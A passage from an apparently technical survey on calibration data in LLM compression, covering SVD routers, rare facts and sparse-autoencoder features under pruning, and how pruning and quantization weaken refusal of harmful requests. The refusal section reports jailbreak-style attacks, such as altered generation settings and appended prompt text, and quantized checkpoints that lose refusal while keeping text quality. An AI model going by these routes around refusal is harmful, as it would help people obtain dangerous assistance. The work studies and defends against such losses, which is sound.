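|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.94 → 7.43 | 15.84 → 14.18 | 44% → 48% |
| 40% | 13.11 → 12.48 | 49.83 → 35.61 | 37% → 41% |
| 60% | 53.74 → 27.18 | 345.49 → 209.92 | 31% → 35% |

At 20% and 40%, perplexity improved proportionally more on C4 than on WikiText-2, which is consistent with PARSE repairing mismatch. But the comparison doesn't hold storage fixed. The model has to store every component that some prompt might need, and storing all the components of a square matrix in factored form takes twice as much space as the original.

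PARSE also can't separate directions that the average has merged. In the earlier example of French and computer code, a router limited to one component would pick $a+b$ for both kinds of text, just as fixed truncation does.

The routers also depend on their own training text. With another compression method, SAES-SVD, at 20%, accuracy was 51% after training the routers on C4, 50% on WikiText-2 and 48% on PTB, a collection of news text. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to domain bias, but that can't be the whole explanation, because routers trained on PTB did worse than those trained on C4 even on PTB itself, with a perplexity of 14.97 against 13.96. PTB may be too narrow to train the routers well.

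### Statistics from the compressed model's own answers

A compressed model that writes a long answer has to continue from its own mistakes, which ordinary calibration text doesn't contain. Tang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *GA-SVD*, observe that SVD-LLM loses more on tasks such as writing short programs than on multiple-choice questions. Their method gathers its statistics from text that the compressed model generates:

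1. Compress the model with ordinary whitening, as in SVD-LLM.
2. Give this compressed model prompts and let it write continuations.
3. Run the original and compressed models on the same continuations, and compute the KL divergence between their predictions at each generated token.
4. Average $xx^\top$ and $gg^\top$ over the generated tokens only, where $g$ is the gradient of this divergence at a layer's output.
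5. Compress the original weights again, using both averages in the two-sided formula from low-rank compression.

The gradients in step 4 would all be zero if the two models agreed, so the method needs a model that compression has already changed. For the same reason, the second average gives little weight to tokens where the first compression did little damage, even if the predictions there are sensitive to further changes. It is therefore not the gradient covariance of the Fisher information.

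Tang and colleagues report that, on Mistral-7B with 20% of the weights removed, GA-SVD had the best results of all the compressed models on programming, mathematical word problems, multiple-choice questions and perplexity. They also applied it to models with up to 70 billion weights. GA-SVD also weights the layer's outputs and uses an evolutionary search to set each matrix's rank, so the generated text alone doesn't explain its lead over SVD-LLM. Because the formula is two-sided, the compressed model can still do worse on a subject that makes up a small share of the prompts, as happened to code with K-FAC.

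## Rare facts and rare features in pruned models

Calibration text may omit rare knowledge, and a rare feature that does occur in it adds little to the activation covariance $A$. Pruning methods that use $A$ might therefore damage rare knowledge most, but results from 2026 are mixed. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, found that models lose facts with rare answers first. But Borobia and colleagues found that rare sparse-autoencoder features survive pruning much better than frequent ones.

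### Early evidence from classifiers

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) examined whether pruning image classifiers affects some classes more than others. At each level of sparsity they trained 30 networks, removing the smallest weights during training. On ImageNet, 90% sparsity lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. At 30% sparsity, 68 classes did so, which is weak evidence because about 50 would pass their significance threshold by chance.

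Hooker and colleagues also compared the pruned networks' most common prediction for each image with that of the unpruned networks. At 90% sparsity, the two predictions differed on 10.3% of the test images. They conclude that compression harms the long tail of infrequent examples, but their ImageNet results are better evidence of harm to difficult images than to rare ones. Unpruned networks classified only about 40% of the images with differing predictions correctly. People who examined a sample found an incorrect or inadequate label on 20% of these images, compared with 9% of other images. Some of the disagreement is probably ordinary variation between trained networks. Storing weights as 16-bit numbers hardly changes a network, yet it changed the most common prediction on 2,019 images, more than the 1,819 at 30% sparsity.

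*As easy as PIE* (Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on text classifiers with eight pruning methods, including random pruning. Pruned and unpruned models disagreed on examples from every class, roughly in proportion to class size except in the most frequent classes. They disagreed mostly on longer texts with harder words. None of the pruning methods in either study averages activations, so pruning can damage some examples more than others even when the method doesn't use $A$.

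### Facts with rare answers

Wang and Bagci damaged eight instruction-tuned language models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting random weights to zero, silencing random hidden units and removing random layers. The other three were Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ. The models performed 16 tasks in four answer formats: choosing among candidates, writing only the answer, writing it in JSON, and writing it twice. Wang and Bagci recorded predictions and thresholds for their main tests before running the analysis.

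In one task, models had to name the capitals of 78 countries. The researchers counted how often each country and its capital occur together in Dolma, an open collection of training text with 2.6 trillion tokens. They measured each fact's survival, defined as the average accuracy on that fact across all the damaged versions of a model. They included only facts that the intact model got right, so its existing errors did not count as losses.

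More frequent facts survived pruning better in all eight models, with a median rank correlation of 0.42. For science questions, the median correlation with answer frequency was 0.38. In a control task, where the model only had to look up a code in its prompt, the correlation was 0.08. The effect is moderate. Averaged over the two recall tasks, the quarter of facts with the most common answers kept 17 percentage points more of their accuracy than the quarter with the rarest.

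### The same losses under random damage

To compare damages of different strength, Wang and Bagci model the share of accuracy that remains as

$$c_m(d) \approx e^{-n_m h(d)} .$$

Here $c_m(d)$ is the accuracy above chance on task and format $m$ at dose $d$, divided by the intact model's accuracy above chance. The strength $h(d)$ is the same for every task, and $n_m$ measures how fragile each task is. If one task has twice the $n_m$ of another, it keeps 64% of its accuracy above chance when the other keeps 80%.

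After the effect of the answer format was separated out, the tasks' fragilities under two kinds of random damage to the same model had a median correlation of 0.90. The correlation between fragility under compression and fragility under random damage was 0.875. It fell to 0.73 without the three most robust tasks and the most fragile one, but was still far above the correlation obtained with shuffled task labels.

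The order also carried over from one model to another under Wanda (0.92) and SparseGPT (0.93), but not under GPTQ (0.095, from only six pairs of models). Tasks with long answers did not follow the pattern reliably either. Wang and Bagci tested reasoning, code, instruction following and function calling in four models, under noise and Wanda. Only 10 of the 16 combinations stayed near the same position in the order, fewer than the 75% the researchers had required. Mathematical reasoning was more fragile under Wanda than under noise in three of the four models.

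Individual facts showed the same agreement as short-answer tasks. The table gives median rank correlations with a fact's survival under each compression method.

| Predictor | Wanda | SparseGPT | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival under random damage | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Frequency of the answer | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

The loss of rare facts under Wanda therefore doesn't show that $A$ is the cause, because random damage, which uses no calibration text, also removes rare facts first. Across the seven kinds of damage, the median correlation between a fact's frequency and its survival ranged from 0.23 to 0.41, and Wanda's falls within that range. Similarly, the curvature edit of OLMo-2 hurt rare factual relations the most, but removing components at random might have done the same.

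The calibration text was also too short for a fact's own frequency to affect $A$ much. Wang and Bagci used 65,536 tokens of web text. Italy and Rome occur together about 900,000 times in Dolma, or once every 2.9 million tokens, so a sample of that length with the same mix of text would have about a 2% chance of containing the pair. Most rarer pairs would also be missing. Common facts could still gain some protection if they share directions with other text in the sample.

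$A$ clearly changes how many weights one can delete. Wang and Bagci zeroed weights at random to cause damage ranging from slight to almost complete failure, which took between 0.5% and 24% of the weights, depending on the model and dose. With Wanda, it took 17% to 75%. The averages therefore made each deletion much less harmful but had little effect on which short-answer abilities failed first.

These results don't rule out a smaller effect of $A$ on rare facts. With a correlation of 0.69, some losses could be specific to Wanda, although measurement noise also lowers the correlation. Wang and Bagci used the same calibration text throughout and did not test pruning by weight size. One could test for this effect by pruning a model to the same average accuracy with different calibration texts, some containing the rare facts and some not.

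### Why less secure answers fail first

Wang and Bagci explain the shared order by the model's margin, the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and the strongest alternative. Suppose an item has margin $m$ and damage changes it by $\sigma(d)\,\xi$, where $\sigma(d)$ grows with the dose and $\xi$ is random. The answer stays correct as long as

$$m + \sigma(d)\,\xi > 0,$$

so its chance of survival depends only on $m/\sigma(d)$. For a task with typical margin $\mu$, the exponential model then requires

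$$-\log c = F\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma(d)}\right) = n\,h(d)$$

for some function $F$. A function of a ratio can split into a product like this only if it is a power of the ratio. The fragility $n$ must therefore be proportional to $\mu^{-\beta}$ for some constant $\beta$.

Across the eight models, the estimates of $\beta$ ranged from 0.74 to 3.07, with a median of 1.95. If $\beta$ is 2, halving the margin makes $n$ four times as large, so damage that leaves one task with 90% of its accuracy leaves a task with half the margin with 66%. The argument applies to any method of choosing which weights to change, provided the changes disturb the margins of different tasks similarly.

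Wang and Bagci suggest that rare facts fail early because they have smaller margins, but the evidence for this is weaker than it is for whole tasks. A fact's margin correlated only weakly (0.09 to 0.13) with its survival under compression, and frequency still predicted survival when they held the margin constant. One reason may be that they measured margins against a few listed alternatives, whereas a written answer has to score higher than everything else the model could write.

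### Obscure entities with common answers

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They applied 11 compression methods to three models and tested them on PopQA, a set of factual questions, grouped by the popularity of the entity in the question. For each group, they divided the compressed model's accuracy by the intact model's. When they pruned in fixed patterns, such as two of every four weights, the ratio for the least popular entities was 23 to 40 percentage points above the overall ratio, while the ratio for the most popular was 4 to 14 points below it. Compressed models still answered questions about popular entities more accurately than questions about unpopular ones, but they had lost a larger share of their original accuracy on the popular ones.

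Wang and Bagci point out that an obscure entity can have a common answer, as in a question about the sport of a little-known footballer. In their own data on capitals, the capital's frequency predicted survival even when the country's frequency was held constant (correlations of 0.48 to 0.70). The country's frequency had almost no effect of its own (−0.22 to 0.18).

Guessing could increase the apparent advantage of obscure entities. Suppose common default guesses make up half of a model's correct answers about obscure entities and a fifth of those about popular ones, and pruning leaves these guesses unchanged. If the pruned model keeps 40% of the facts it really knew about obscure entities and 50% of those about popular ones, its accuracy falls to 70% of the original level for obscure entities and 60% for popular ones. The model would seem to do better on obscure entities even though it lost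 a larger share of its real knowledge about them.

Wang and Bagci also object that Wu and colleagues did not restrict the comparison to facts the intact model knew, which is only partly right. Wu and colleagues also report how many previously correct answers became wrong, and obscure entities again did better. When they removed 5% of a model by dropping layers, it lost 19% of its correct answers about the least popular entities and 38–40% of those in the other groups. However, some of the originally correct answers may have been guesses.

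Wu and colleagues found a less consistent pattern on a second benchmark, Head-to-Tail. The answer-frequency explanation is plausible, but Wang and Bagci did not test it on PopQA, and 78 countries cover a much narrower range of popularity than PopQA's entities. Counting the frequencies of PopQA's answers would be a better test.

### The survival of rare features

Borobia and colleagues examined the internal features of pruned models instead of testing their answers. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations of unpruned and pruned versions of three small language models. They counted a feature from the unpruned model's SAE as surviving if it and a feature from the pruned model's SAE were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They divided the features into fifths by how often each was active, and the table gives the percentage of each fifth that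 survived.

| Model and pruning | All features | Rarest fifth | Most frequent fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, size, 30% | 52.1 | 76.0 | 14.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 30% | 66.9 | 85.2 | 35.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, size, 30% | 21.3 | 26.5 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda, 30% | 79.4 | 86.7 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, size, 50% | 51.1 | 77.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 50% | 71.1 | 91.3 | 22.9 |

In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell at every step from rarer to more frequent features. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features are more vulnerable because they share weights with many others, while rare features rely on more specialized sets of weights. The pattern appears with pruning by weight size as well as with Wanda, so activation averages can't be its only cause.

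### Whether the autoencoders share a starting point

These survival rates have a serious problem. When Borobia and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same model from different random seeds, only 1.1–3.9% of the features matched. But when they compared an SAE trained on the unpruned model with one trained on a moderately pruned model, 50–80% often matched. Pruning should not make two separately trained SAEs agree more than they would if trained on the same model.

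Borobia and colleagues take this gap as a sign that their results reflect real effects of pruning. The gap more likely arose because the two SAEs in each comparison started from the same random weights. The paper uses "seed 0" as the reference for all comparisons between conditions, which suggests a shared seed, but it doesn't state whether the initial weights were the same.

A shared start could favour rare features in particular. These are TopK SAEs, so a feature receives gradients only on tokens where it is among the 64 most active. Rare features receive gradients least often and may stay close to their starting directions in both SAEs. If two features each keep a cosine similarity of $\alpha$ with a common starting direction, and otherwise move in unrelated directions, the similarity between them is about $\alpha^2$. This passes the threshold of 0.7 if $\alpha$ is at least 0.84, so each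 feature could turn by up to 33 degrees towards something quite different and the pair would still count as a match.

The seed comparison gives an upper bound on how many rare features could match without this help. On the unpruned Gemma 3 model, 2.7% of all features matched between seeds. Even if every match were in the rarest fifth, only 13.5% of that fifth would have matched. After pruning by size at 30% sparsity, the reported match rate for the rarest fifth is 76.0%.

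This doesn't prove that the rare features failed to move. SAEs with the same start might also learn the same features because the two models are similar, and the rare ones might actually change less. The Gemma 2 result also complicates the explanation, because only 26.5% of its rarest features survived pruning by size, far fewer than if they had all stayed near their starting points. Some may have become active more often in the damaged model and so received more training. Comparing the trained features with their starting directions would show how far they moved, and repeating the comparison between models with different seeds would show how much the shared start contributes.

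### Wanda and the preservation of features

Wanda's advantage over pruning by size is easier to trust, because any effect of a shared seed would apply to both methods. Borobia and colleagues also avoided the seed problem by testing an existing SAE trained only on the unpruned Gemma 3 model. The SAE left 1.1% of the variance in the unpruned model's activations unexplained. At 30% sparsity, the unexplained share rose to 1.6% with Wanda and 2.4% with pruning by size. At 50% sparsity, it reached 2.4% with Wanda and 7.7% with pruning by size.

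But preserving features in this sense doesn't mean preserving the model's abilities. In Gemma 3 at 30% sparsity, Wanda kept more features than pruning by size but led to worse perplexity (822 against 333). At 50% sparsity with Wanda, perplexity was 34,020, compared with 64 for the unpruned model, although the existing SAE still explained 97.6% of the variance. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE still usefully explains how the model makes its predictions.

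Borobia and colleagues also asked whether surviving features matter more to the model's predictions. They passed activations through the SAE, removed one feature, and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered outputs. In the unpruned Gemma 3 model, the average divergence was 0.695 for the 100 features with the best matches after pruning and 0.696 for the 100 with the worst. The other comparisons gave similarly small differences, and Borobia and colleagues conclude that survival doesn't predict causal importance.

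However, this test may barely measure the effect of single features. The average feature in these SAEs is active on only 0.7% of tokens, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. The SAE's reconstruction also misses about 37% of the variance in the activations, so substituting it for them disturbs the model whichever feature is removed. If the original output came from the unmodified model, this disturbance probably accounts for most of the 0.695. Comparing the output with and without the feature, using the SAE's reconstruction both times, would isolate the feature's effect.

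Rarity also means different things in the results for facts and features. A fact can have a rare answer but depend on features that are active in many other contexts. Even if a direction in the activations survives pruning, the model may answer incorrectly because later layers may no longer use that direction properly.

Conversely, a model can lose part of an internal mechanism and still answer correctly. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, cite a result by Duan in which rounding Gemma 2 2B to 7-bit integers degraded 18.7% of the active features, measured with a fixed SAE, while perplexity improved. In their own experiments, they damaged attention heads that retrieve a name from earlier in a sentence and measured how far the model's preference for the correct name fell. When the damage alone would have lowered this preference by 0.5, the rest of a 410-million-parameter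 model compensated completely, but in a 12-billion-parameter model the preference still fell by 0.38. The models that Borobia and colleagues studied have only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so the same loss of features could affect the answers of bigger models more.

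## Refusal of harmful requests after pruning and quantization

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a crime. Refusal is a hard case for compression methods that use the activation covariance $A$, because it matters on very few inputs and a single failure can be serious. The usual calibration text, from web pages or Wikipedia, contains almost no requests to an assistant, let alone refusals.

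Calibrating on real conversations would not help much by itself. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, answers are 500 tokens long, and the first 5 tokens determine whether the model refuses. Then only one answer token in 100,000 helps determine whether the model refuses a harmful request, and a calibration set of 262,144 tokens contains about three such tokens.

Calibrating on ordinary text does less harm to refusal if refusal shares activation directions with that text, because calibration would then protect those directions. Refusal could also fail for reasons unrelated to calibration, since abilities with small margins tend to fail first under any kind of damage.

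### Calibrating on refused requests

Chhabra and Khalili came closest to a direct test. They pruned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 50% sparsity with Wanda, using two calibration sets. One contained general instructions with safety-related examples removed. The other contained harmful requests and Llama 2's refusals of them.

They then tested the models on 100 other requests from the same benchmark, and counted an answer as a failure if it contained none of the usual refusal phrases. Some tests used plain requests, and others used an attack that changed the text-generation settings or added text to the prompt. Some tests also left out the chat format, the markers that normally surround a user's message. The table gives failure rates as percentages.

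| Model and test | Unpruned | Calibrated on refused requests | Calibrated on general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, plain request, no chat format | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| Llama 2, settings attack, chat format | 0.6 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Llama 2, settings attack, no chat format | 27.0 | 26.0 | 31.6 |
| Llama 2, prompt attack | 9 | 13 | 24 |
| Llama 3, plain request, no chat format | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 3, settings attack, chat format | 5.4 | 7.0 | 11.2 |
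| Llama 3, settings attack, no chat format | 4.6 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3, prompt attack | 1 | 4 | 13 |

Calibrating on refused requests gave fewer failures in seven of the eight comparisons and the same number in the eighth. The largest gaps, 11 and 9 points under the prompt attack, are each about twice their standard error if the outcomes are independent. Together the comparisons are reasonable evidence of an effect, though each is weak on its own.

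The mixture formula for $A$ implies that protecting refusal will reduce performance on other tasks. On five general tasks, Llama 2 averaged 59.5% after calibration on refused requests and 61.2% after calibration on general instructions. For Llama 3, the averages were 61.4% and 61.7%. These differences are small and could be noise.

Pruning by weight size, which uses no calibration text, did far more damage. Llama 2 then failed on 60% of plain requests and 35% of those with the prompt attack. So even averages from text without refusals protect refusal to a large extent, presumably because it shares directions with ordinary text. (Some of the difference is general damage, since average accuracy on the five tasks also fell to 53.6%.)

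The conditions of this test favor calibration on refusals. The calibration set contained only refusals, and its requests came from the same benchmark as the test requests, so the two sets probably resemble each other. We don't know how well a small share of refusals mixed into ordinary text would work, or whether the method also preserves refusals of other kinds of harmful request. Counting phrases is also a crude measure, because it scores gibberish as a failure to refuse and an answer that apologizes and then complies as a refusal.

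### The direction associated with refusal

Chhabra and Khalili also measured how compression changed a direction associated with refusal, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The table gives the cosine similarity between the direction before and after compression, where 1 means no change. The LLM.int8() method stores weights in 8 bits.

| Compression | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
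|---|---|---|
| Wanda, general instructions | 0.539 | 0.902 |
| Wanda, refused requests | 0.351 | 0.732 |
| Pruning by size | 0.337 | – |
| LLM.int8() | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| AWQ | 0.996 | 0.994 |

They conclude that a change in this direction is associated with a loss of refusal, but their Wanda results don't fit this. The direction changed more when they calibrated on refused requests, yet those models failed less often or equally often. They also selected the layer to measure separately in each model. Calibrating on refused requests changed the selected layer in both models, so the low similarities may come partly from comparing different layers.

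They also use the nearly unchanged direction in quantized models to explain why quantization harms refusal less than pruning does. They rely on earlier work for evidence of that difference, because their own table of failure rates covers only pruned models.

### Quantized models that still write well

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested quantized models directly, with much less reassuring results. It compared 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. The formats included 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ, which both use calibration text, and seven precision levels of GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. GGUF's standard formats can round weights without calibration text.

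Kadadekar looked for cases where refusal fell by at least 10 points while text quality improved or stayed within 2 points of the baseline. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints met both criteria. The measure of text quality is BERTScore, which compares the model's text with a reference answer. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Format | Text quality | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
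| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |

Somebody who checked only text quality would probably approve all of these. That check does catch other failures, such as both 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which lost quality and safety together.

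The number of bits can't easily explain the losses. Q4_K_M, a GGUF format, also uses roughly 4 bits per weight, but none of the six models fitted the pattern in that format. According to a language model that judged the answers, refusal changed by at most 2.7 points in Q4_K_M and 16.4 in the roughly 2-bit format, compared with as much as 57 for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ.

Kadadekar never varied the calibration text within a format, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of how the formats group weights for rounding and which matrices they store more precisely. The 8-point rise in text quality is also odd for a compressed model. If the AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints ran with different software or a different prompt format from their baselines, that alone could have changed both quality and refusal. In Chhabra and Khalili's tests, for example, leaving out the chat format raised the unpruned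 Llama 2's failures under the settings attack from 0.6% to 27%.

The labels are fairly reliable. Labels from a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, matched the original judge's on 91% of the answers to harmful requests, and using them did not remove any checkpoint from the list. Matching refusal phrases was much less reliable, and for Mistral 7B in Q4_K_M it differed from the judge by 65 points. Chhabra and Khalili's failure rates depend on phrase matching alone, so they warrant caution.

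Kadadekar also correlated measures of quality with measures of safety across the formats of each model. For all 36 pairs of measures, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. With six models, the signs would disagree for about 31 pairs in 32 even if quality and safety were unrelated, so the mixed signs don't show that the relationship is opposite in different models. Either way, measuring quality can't replace testing refusal.

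Four measurements inside the models also failed to identify the dangerous checkpoints:

- The change in uncertainty about the first token of the answer was similar in dangerous and safe checkpoints.
- The direction associated with refusal kept a cosine similarity above 0.97 in every quantized checkpoint, whether or not refusal had fallen.
- Changes in the model's confidence had almost no relationship to the losses.
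- The neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was no more true of the dangerous checkpoints than of the rest.

Refusal often failed here even though the refusal direction survived, which undermines Chhabra and Khalili's explanation of why quantized models are safer. The extra rounding error fits the worry that ordinary calibration text neglects refusal, though it could also arise because the affected neurons have larger weights. This part of the study included only 11 quantized checkpoints, so it could have missed a moderately useful measurement.

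The wording of the refusals was a better guide to the loss of refusal. Models that refused less often also began their refusals in more varied ways. An index built from four features of the wording flagged all ten combinations that refused much less often but lost little or no quality, including three in GGUF formats. It also flagged 12 others. Kadadekar fitted the index to the same data. Computing it requires the model's answers to harmful requests, so it saves little work compared with testing refusal directly.

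The study has a single author and covers only single-turn requests in English. Its results may not apply to larger models, which often tolerate compression better.

### Refusal and breakdown in a vision-language model

A pruned model can stop giving harmful answers because its answers have become incoherent. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts refusals and incoherent answers separately. It tests LLaVA-v1.6-13B, which answers questions about images, on 420 harmful inputs and uses a language model to judge the answers. The table gives percentages.

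| Compression | Harmful answer | Coherent refusal | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 39.0 | 0.0 |
| 4-bit quantization | 64.2 | 33.9 | 1.9 |
| Wanda, 10% | 61.6 | 37.0 | 1.4 |
| Wanda, 30% | 64.4 | 31.7 | 3.8 |
| Wanda, 50% | 56.1 | 22.0 | 22.0 |

At 50% sparsity, the share of refusals among coherent answers fell from 39% to 28%, even though the model gave fewer harmful answers overall. After 4-bit quantization, the share was 35%.

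They also tested whether refusal depends on particular components of the model. They selected 30 supposedly safety-critical components based on how strongly each influenced the model's preference for refusing. After half the weights in these components were pruned, 32.5% of responses were genuine refusals. Pruning random sets of 30 components gave an average of 32.6%, so the selected components were no more important to refusal than random ones.

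Elluru and colleagues conclude that refusal is spread across many components. But their test is coarse, because there were only 81 components and nearly all were whole attention or feed-forward blocks. A random set of 30 would share about 11 components with the selected set, which makes the two conditions more alike. The model also complied with most harmful requests before any pruning, so pruning could not reduce refusal by much.

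At a finer scale, Wei and colleagues reported in 2024 that about 3% of weights are important for refusal but not for general tasks. The two findings are compatible because those weights could be spread across most of the components.

### A loss that includes the model before fine-tuning

One remedy leaves the calibration text alone and changes what the compression method tries to preserve. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, point out that output error treats all changes to a model's predictions alike, including those that undo its safety training. Their method uses two reference models. One is the chat model, with predictions $p_{\text{chat}}$, and the other is the same model before fine-tuning, with predictions $p_{\text{base}}$. If $q$ stands for the quantized model's predictions, the loss is

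$$L = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{chat}} \,\|\, q) - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, q).$$

The first term keeps the quantized model close to the chat model, and the second moves it away from the base model. To reduce noise, the method computes the first term only on the 500 tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probabilities, and the second only on the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the chat and base models. It then uses the loss to choose function-preserving rotations and scales for the activations, because these transformations affect how much damage rounding does. Finally, GPTQ rounds the weights.

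Wee and colleagues quantized both weights and activations to 4 bits, which is harsher than quantizing weights alone. The table shows the effect of replacing the loss in OSTQuant, the method they built on, with their own. Safety means accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety.

| Model | Safety, unquantized | Safety | Perplexity | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 57.5% → 60.1% | 8.29 → 8.41 | 65.3% → 65.5% |
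| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 48.9% → 49.7% | 7.28 → 7.56 | 60.2% → 59.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.4% | 66.5% → 66.8% | 8.18 → 8.23 | 67.0% → 66.4% |

The method adds only four minutes to the 22 needed for Llama 2 7B, but it requires the model from before fine-tuning, which developers don't always release. Only the gain on Llama 3.1 is sizeable, and part of it may come from using the highest-scoring value of $\alpha$, 0.75, for the main results. The safety score was 58.7%, 58.1%, 60.1% and 59.0% with $\alpha$ at 0.2, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which suggests noise of about a point.

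Answering questions about safety also differs from refusing harmful requests, but Wee and colleagues tested whether Qwen2 7B complies with harmful requests and report that their method did best on that test too.

The paper argues that, without the token selection and with $\alpha = 1$, the loss is lowest when the quantized model matches the chat model exactly. This is wrong. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens. The chat model gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives each 0.5. If the quantized model gives the first token probability $q$, the loss is, up to a constant,

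$$-0.4 \log q + 0.4 \log(1-q).$$

This is −0.88 at $q = 0.9$ and −1.84 at $q = 0.99$, and falls without limit as $q$ approaches 1. Exaggerating whatever fine-tuning changed therefore lowers the loss. That may be why perplexity reached about 69,000 when Wee and colleagues used all tokens with $\alpha = 1$. With the token selection, it stayed at 8.43.

The calibration text was 128 samples from WikiText-2 and contained no harmful requests. The method can therefore only preserve the changes that fine-tuning made to the model's predictions on Wikipedia articles. It preserves refusal to the extent that refusal depends on the same parameters.

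### Separate goals for harmless and harmful inputs

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, put harmful requests into the calibration set and gave them a goal of their own. They first trained a simple linear classifier for each layer of a model that refused reliably. It separates the average activations $h$ of harmful and harmless inputs by the sign of $w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ and $b$ are constants. Their method then adjusts the quantization to minimize one of two quantities, depending on the input:

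- For a harmless input, it minimizes the squared error of the layer's output, as usual.
- For a harmful input, it minimizes $\lambda \log(1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)})$, where $\lambda$ is a constant. This moves the activations further onto the harmful side of the boundary, where the original model tended to refuse.

A single activation covariance is not enough to define this goal. The method needs the harmful inputs themselves, because it must distinguish them from other inputs and because the logarithm is not a quadratic function of the activations.

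Tan and colleagues applied this to models that had become much less likely to refuse harmful requests after later fine-tuning, and quantized them to 8 bits. The table compares these models before and after.

| Model | Harmful answers | Accuracy on general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.2% → 8.7% | 48.3% → 47.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.1% → 4.0% | 68.8% → 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.4% → 5.8% | 74.3% → 72.8% |

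For the 7B Llama model, the procedure took 1.4 GPU hours and used about 7 GB of memory, while the fine-tuning took 14.5 GPU hours. The procedure requires harmful requests but no written refusals to them.

The gains are large, but they don't show how well the method would repair damage from compression, because fine-tuning had caused the loss of refusal and 8-bit quantization normally does little harm. A test on models that lost refusal through 4-bit quantization or pruning would be more relevant. The accuracy scores also wouldn't measure whether the repaired models had begun to refuse harmless requests.

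### Scoring weights with and without a safety prompt

Li, Wang and Duan (2026), in *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining*, changed Wanda's score instead. They ran the model on 128 images of harmful content, once with a prompt telling it to refuse such content and once without. Their score for a weight is

$$|W_{ij}|\,\sqrt{\max\big(A^{\text{safe}}_{jj} - A^{\text{plain}}_{jj},\, 0\big)},$$

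up to a constant factor, where the two matrices are the activation covariances with and without the safety prompt. The score is high for weights on activations that become stronger when the prompt is present.

In principle, this could delete weights the model badly needs. An activation with a mean square of 100 under both conditions gives all its weights a score of zero, while one whose mean square rises from 0 to 0.01 gives them nonzero scores. In practice, accuracy on ordinary tasks at 50% sparsity was similar to Wanda's for two of the three main models. One possible reason is that large activations also tend to change the most.

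The table gives the percentage of safe answers to harmful requests at 50% sparsity with the safety prompt. The first four models process images and text, and their scores are averages over three benchmarks. The last two process only text, and their scores come from a different set of requests.

| Model | Unpruned | Wanda | Safety-prompt score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral 7B | 78.0 | 70.4 | 83.5 |
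| InstructBLIP 7B | 86.6 | 94.4 | 96.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 90.6 | 89.8 | 99.2 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 82.8 | 79.5 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 90.2 | 96.4 | 99.3 |
| Vicuna 7B | 13.0 | 13.7 | 8.2 |

The method beats Wanda on every model except Vicuna, where it makes the safety prompt less effective than before pruning. Vicuna refuses so rarely that there may be little refusal behavior for the score to measure.

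Some of the apparent safety gains may again come from the model breaking down. Li and colleagues used a classifier that labels each answer safe or unsafe, so incoherent text can count as safe. They also repeated the procedure with an ordinary prompt in place of the safety prompt. At 50% sparsity, the ordinary prompt gave the LLaVA model higher safety scores on both benchmarks they compared (100% against 89.2%, and 94.7% against 92.0%), but lower accuracy at reading text in images (47.5% against 57.5%). Even with the safety prompt, that accuracy fell from 64.5% at 20% sparsity to 57.5% at 50%.

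More calibration data did not steadily improve refusal. In tests on Qwen2-VL 7B with 2 to 512 calibration samples, safety peaked at around 64 samples and then declined. Part of the decline could be chance, since safety also varied across six repeated runs with 128 samples, slightly at 20% sparsity and considerably more at 50%. A real decline would mean that both the importance score and sampling noise are problems.

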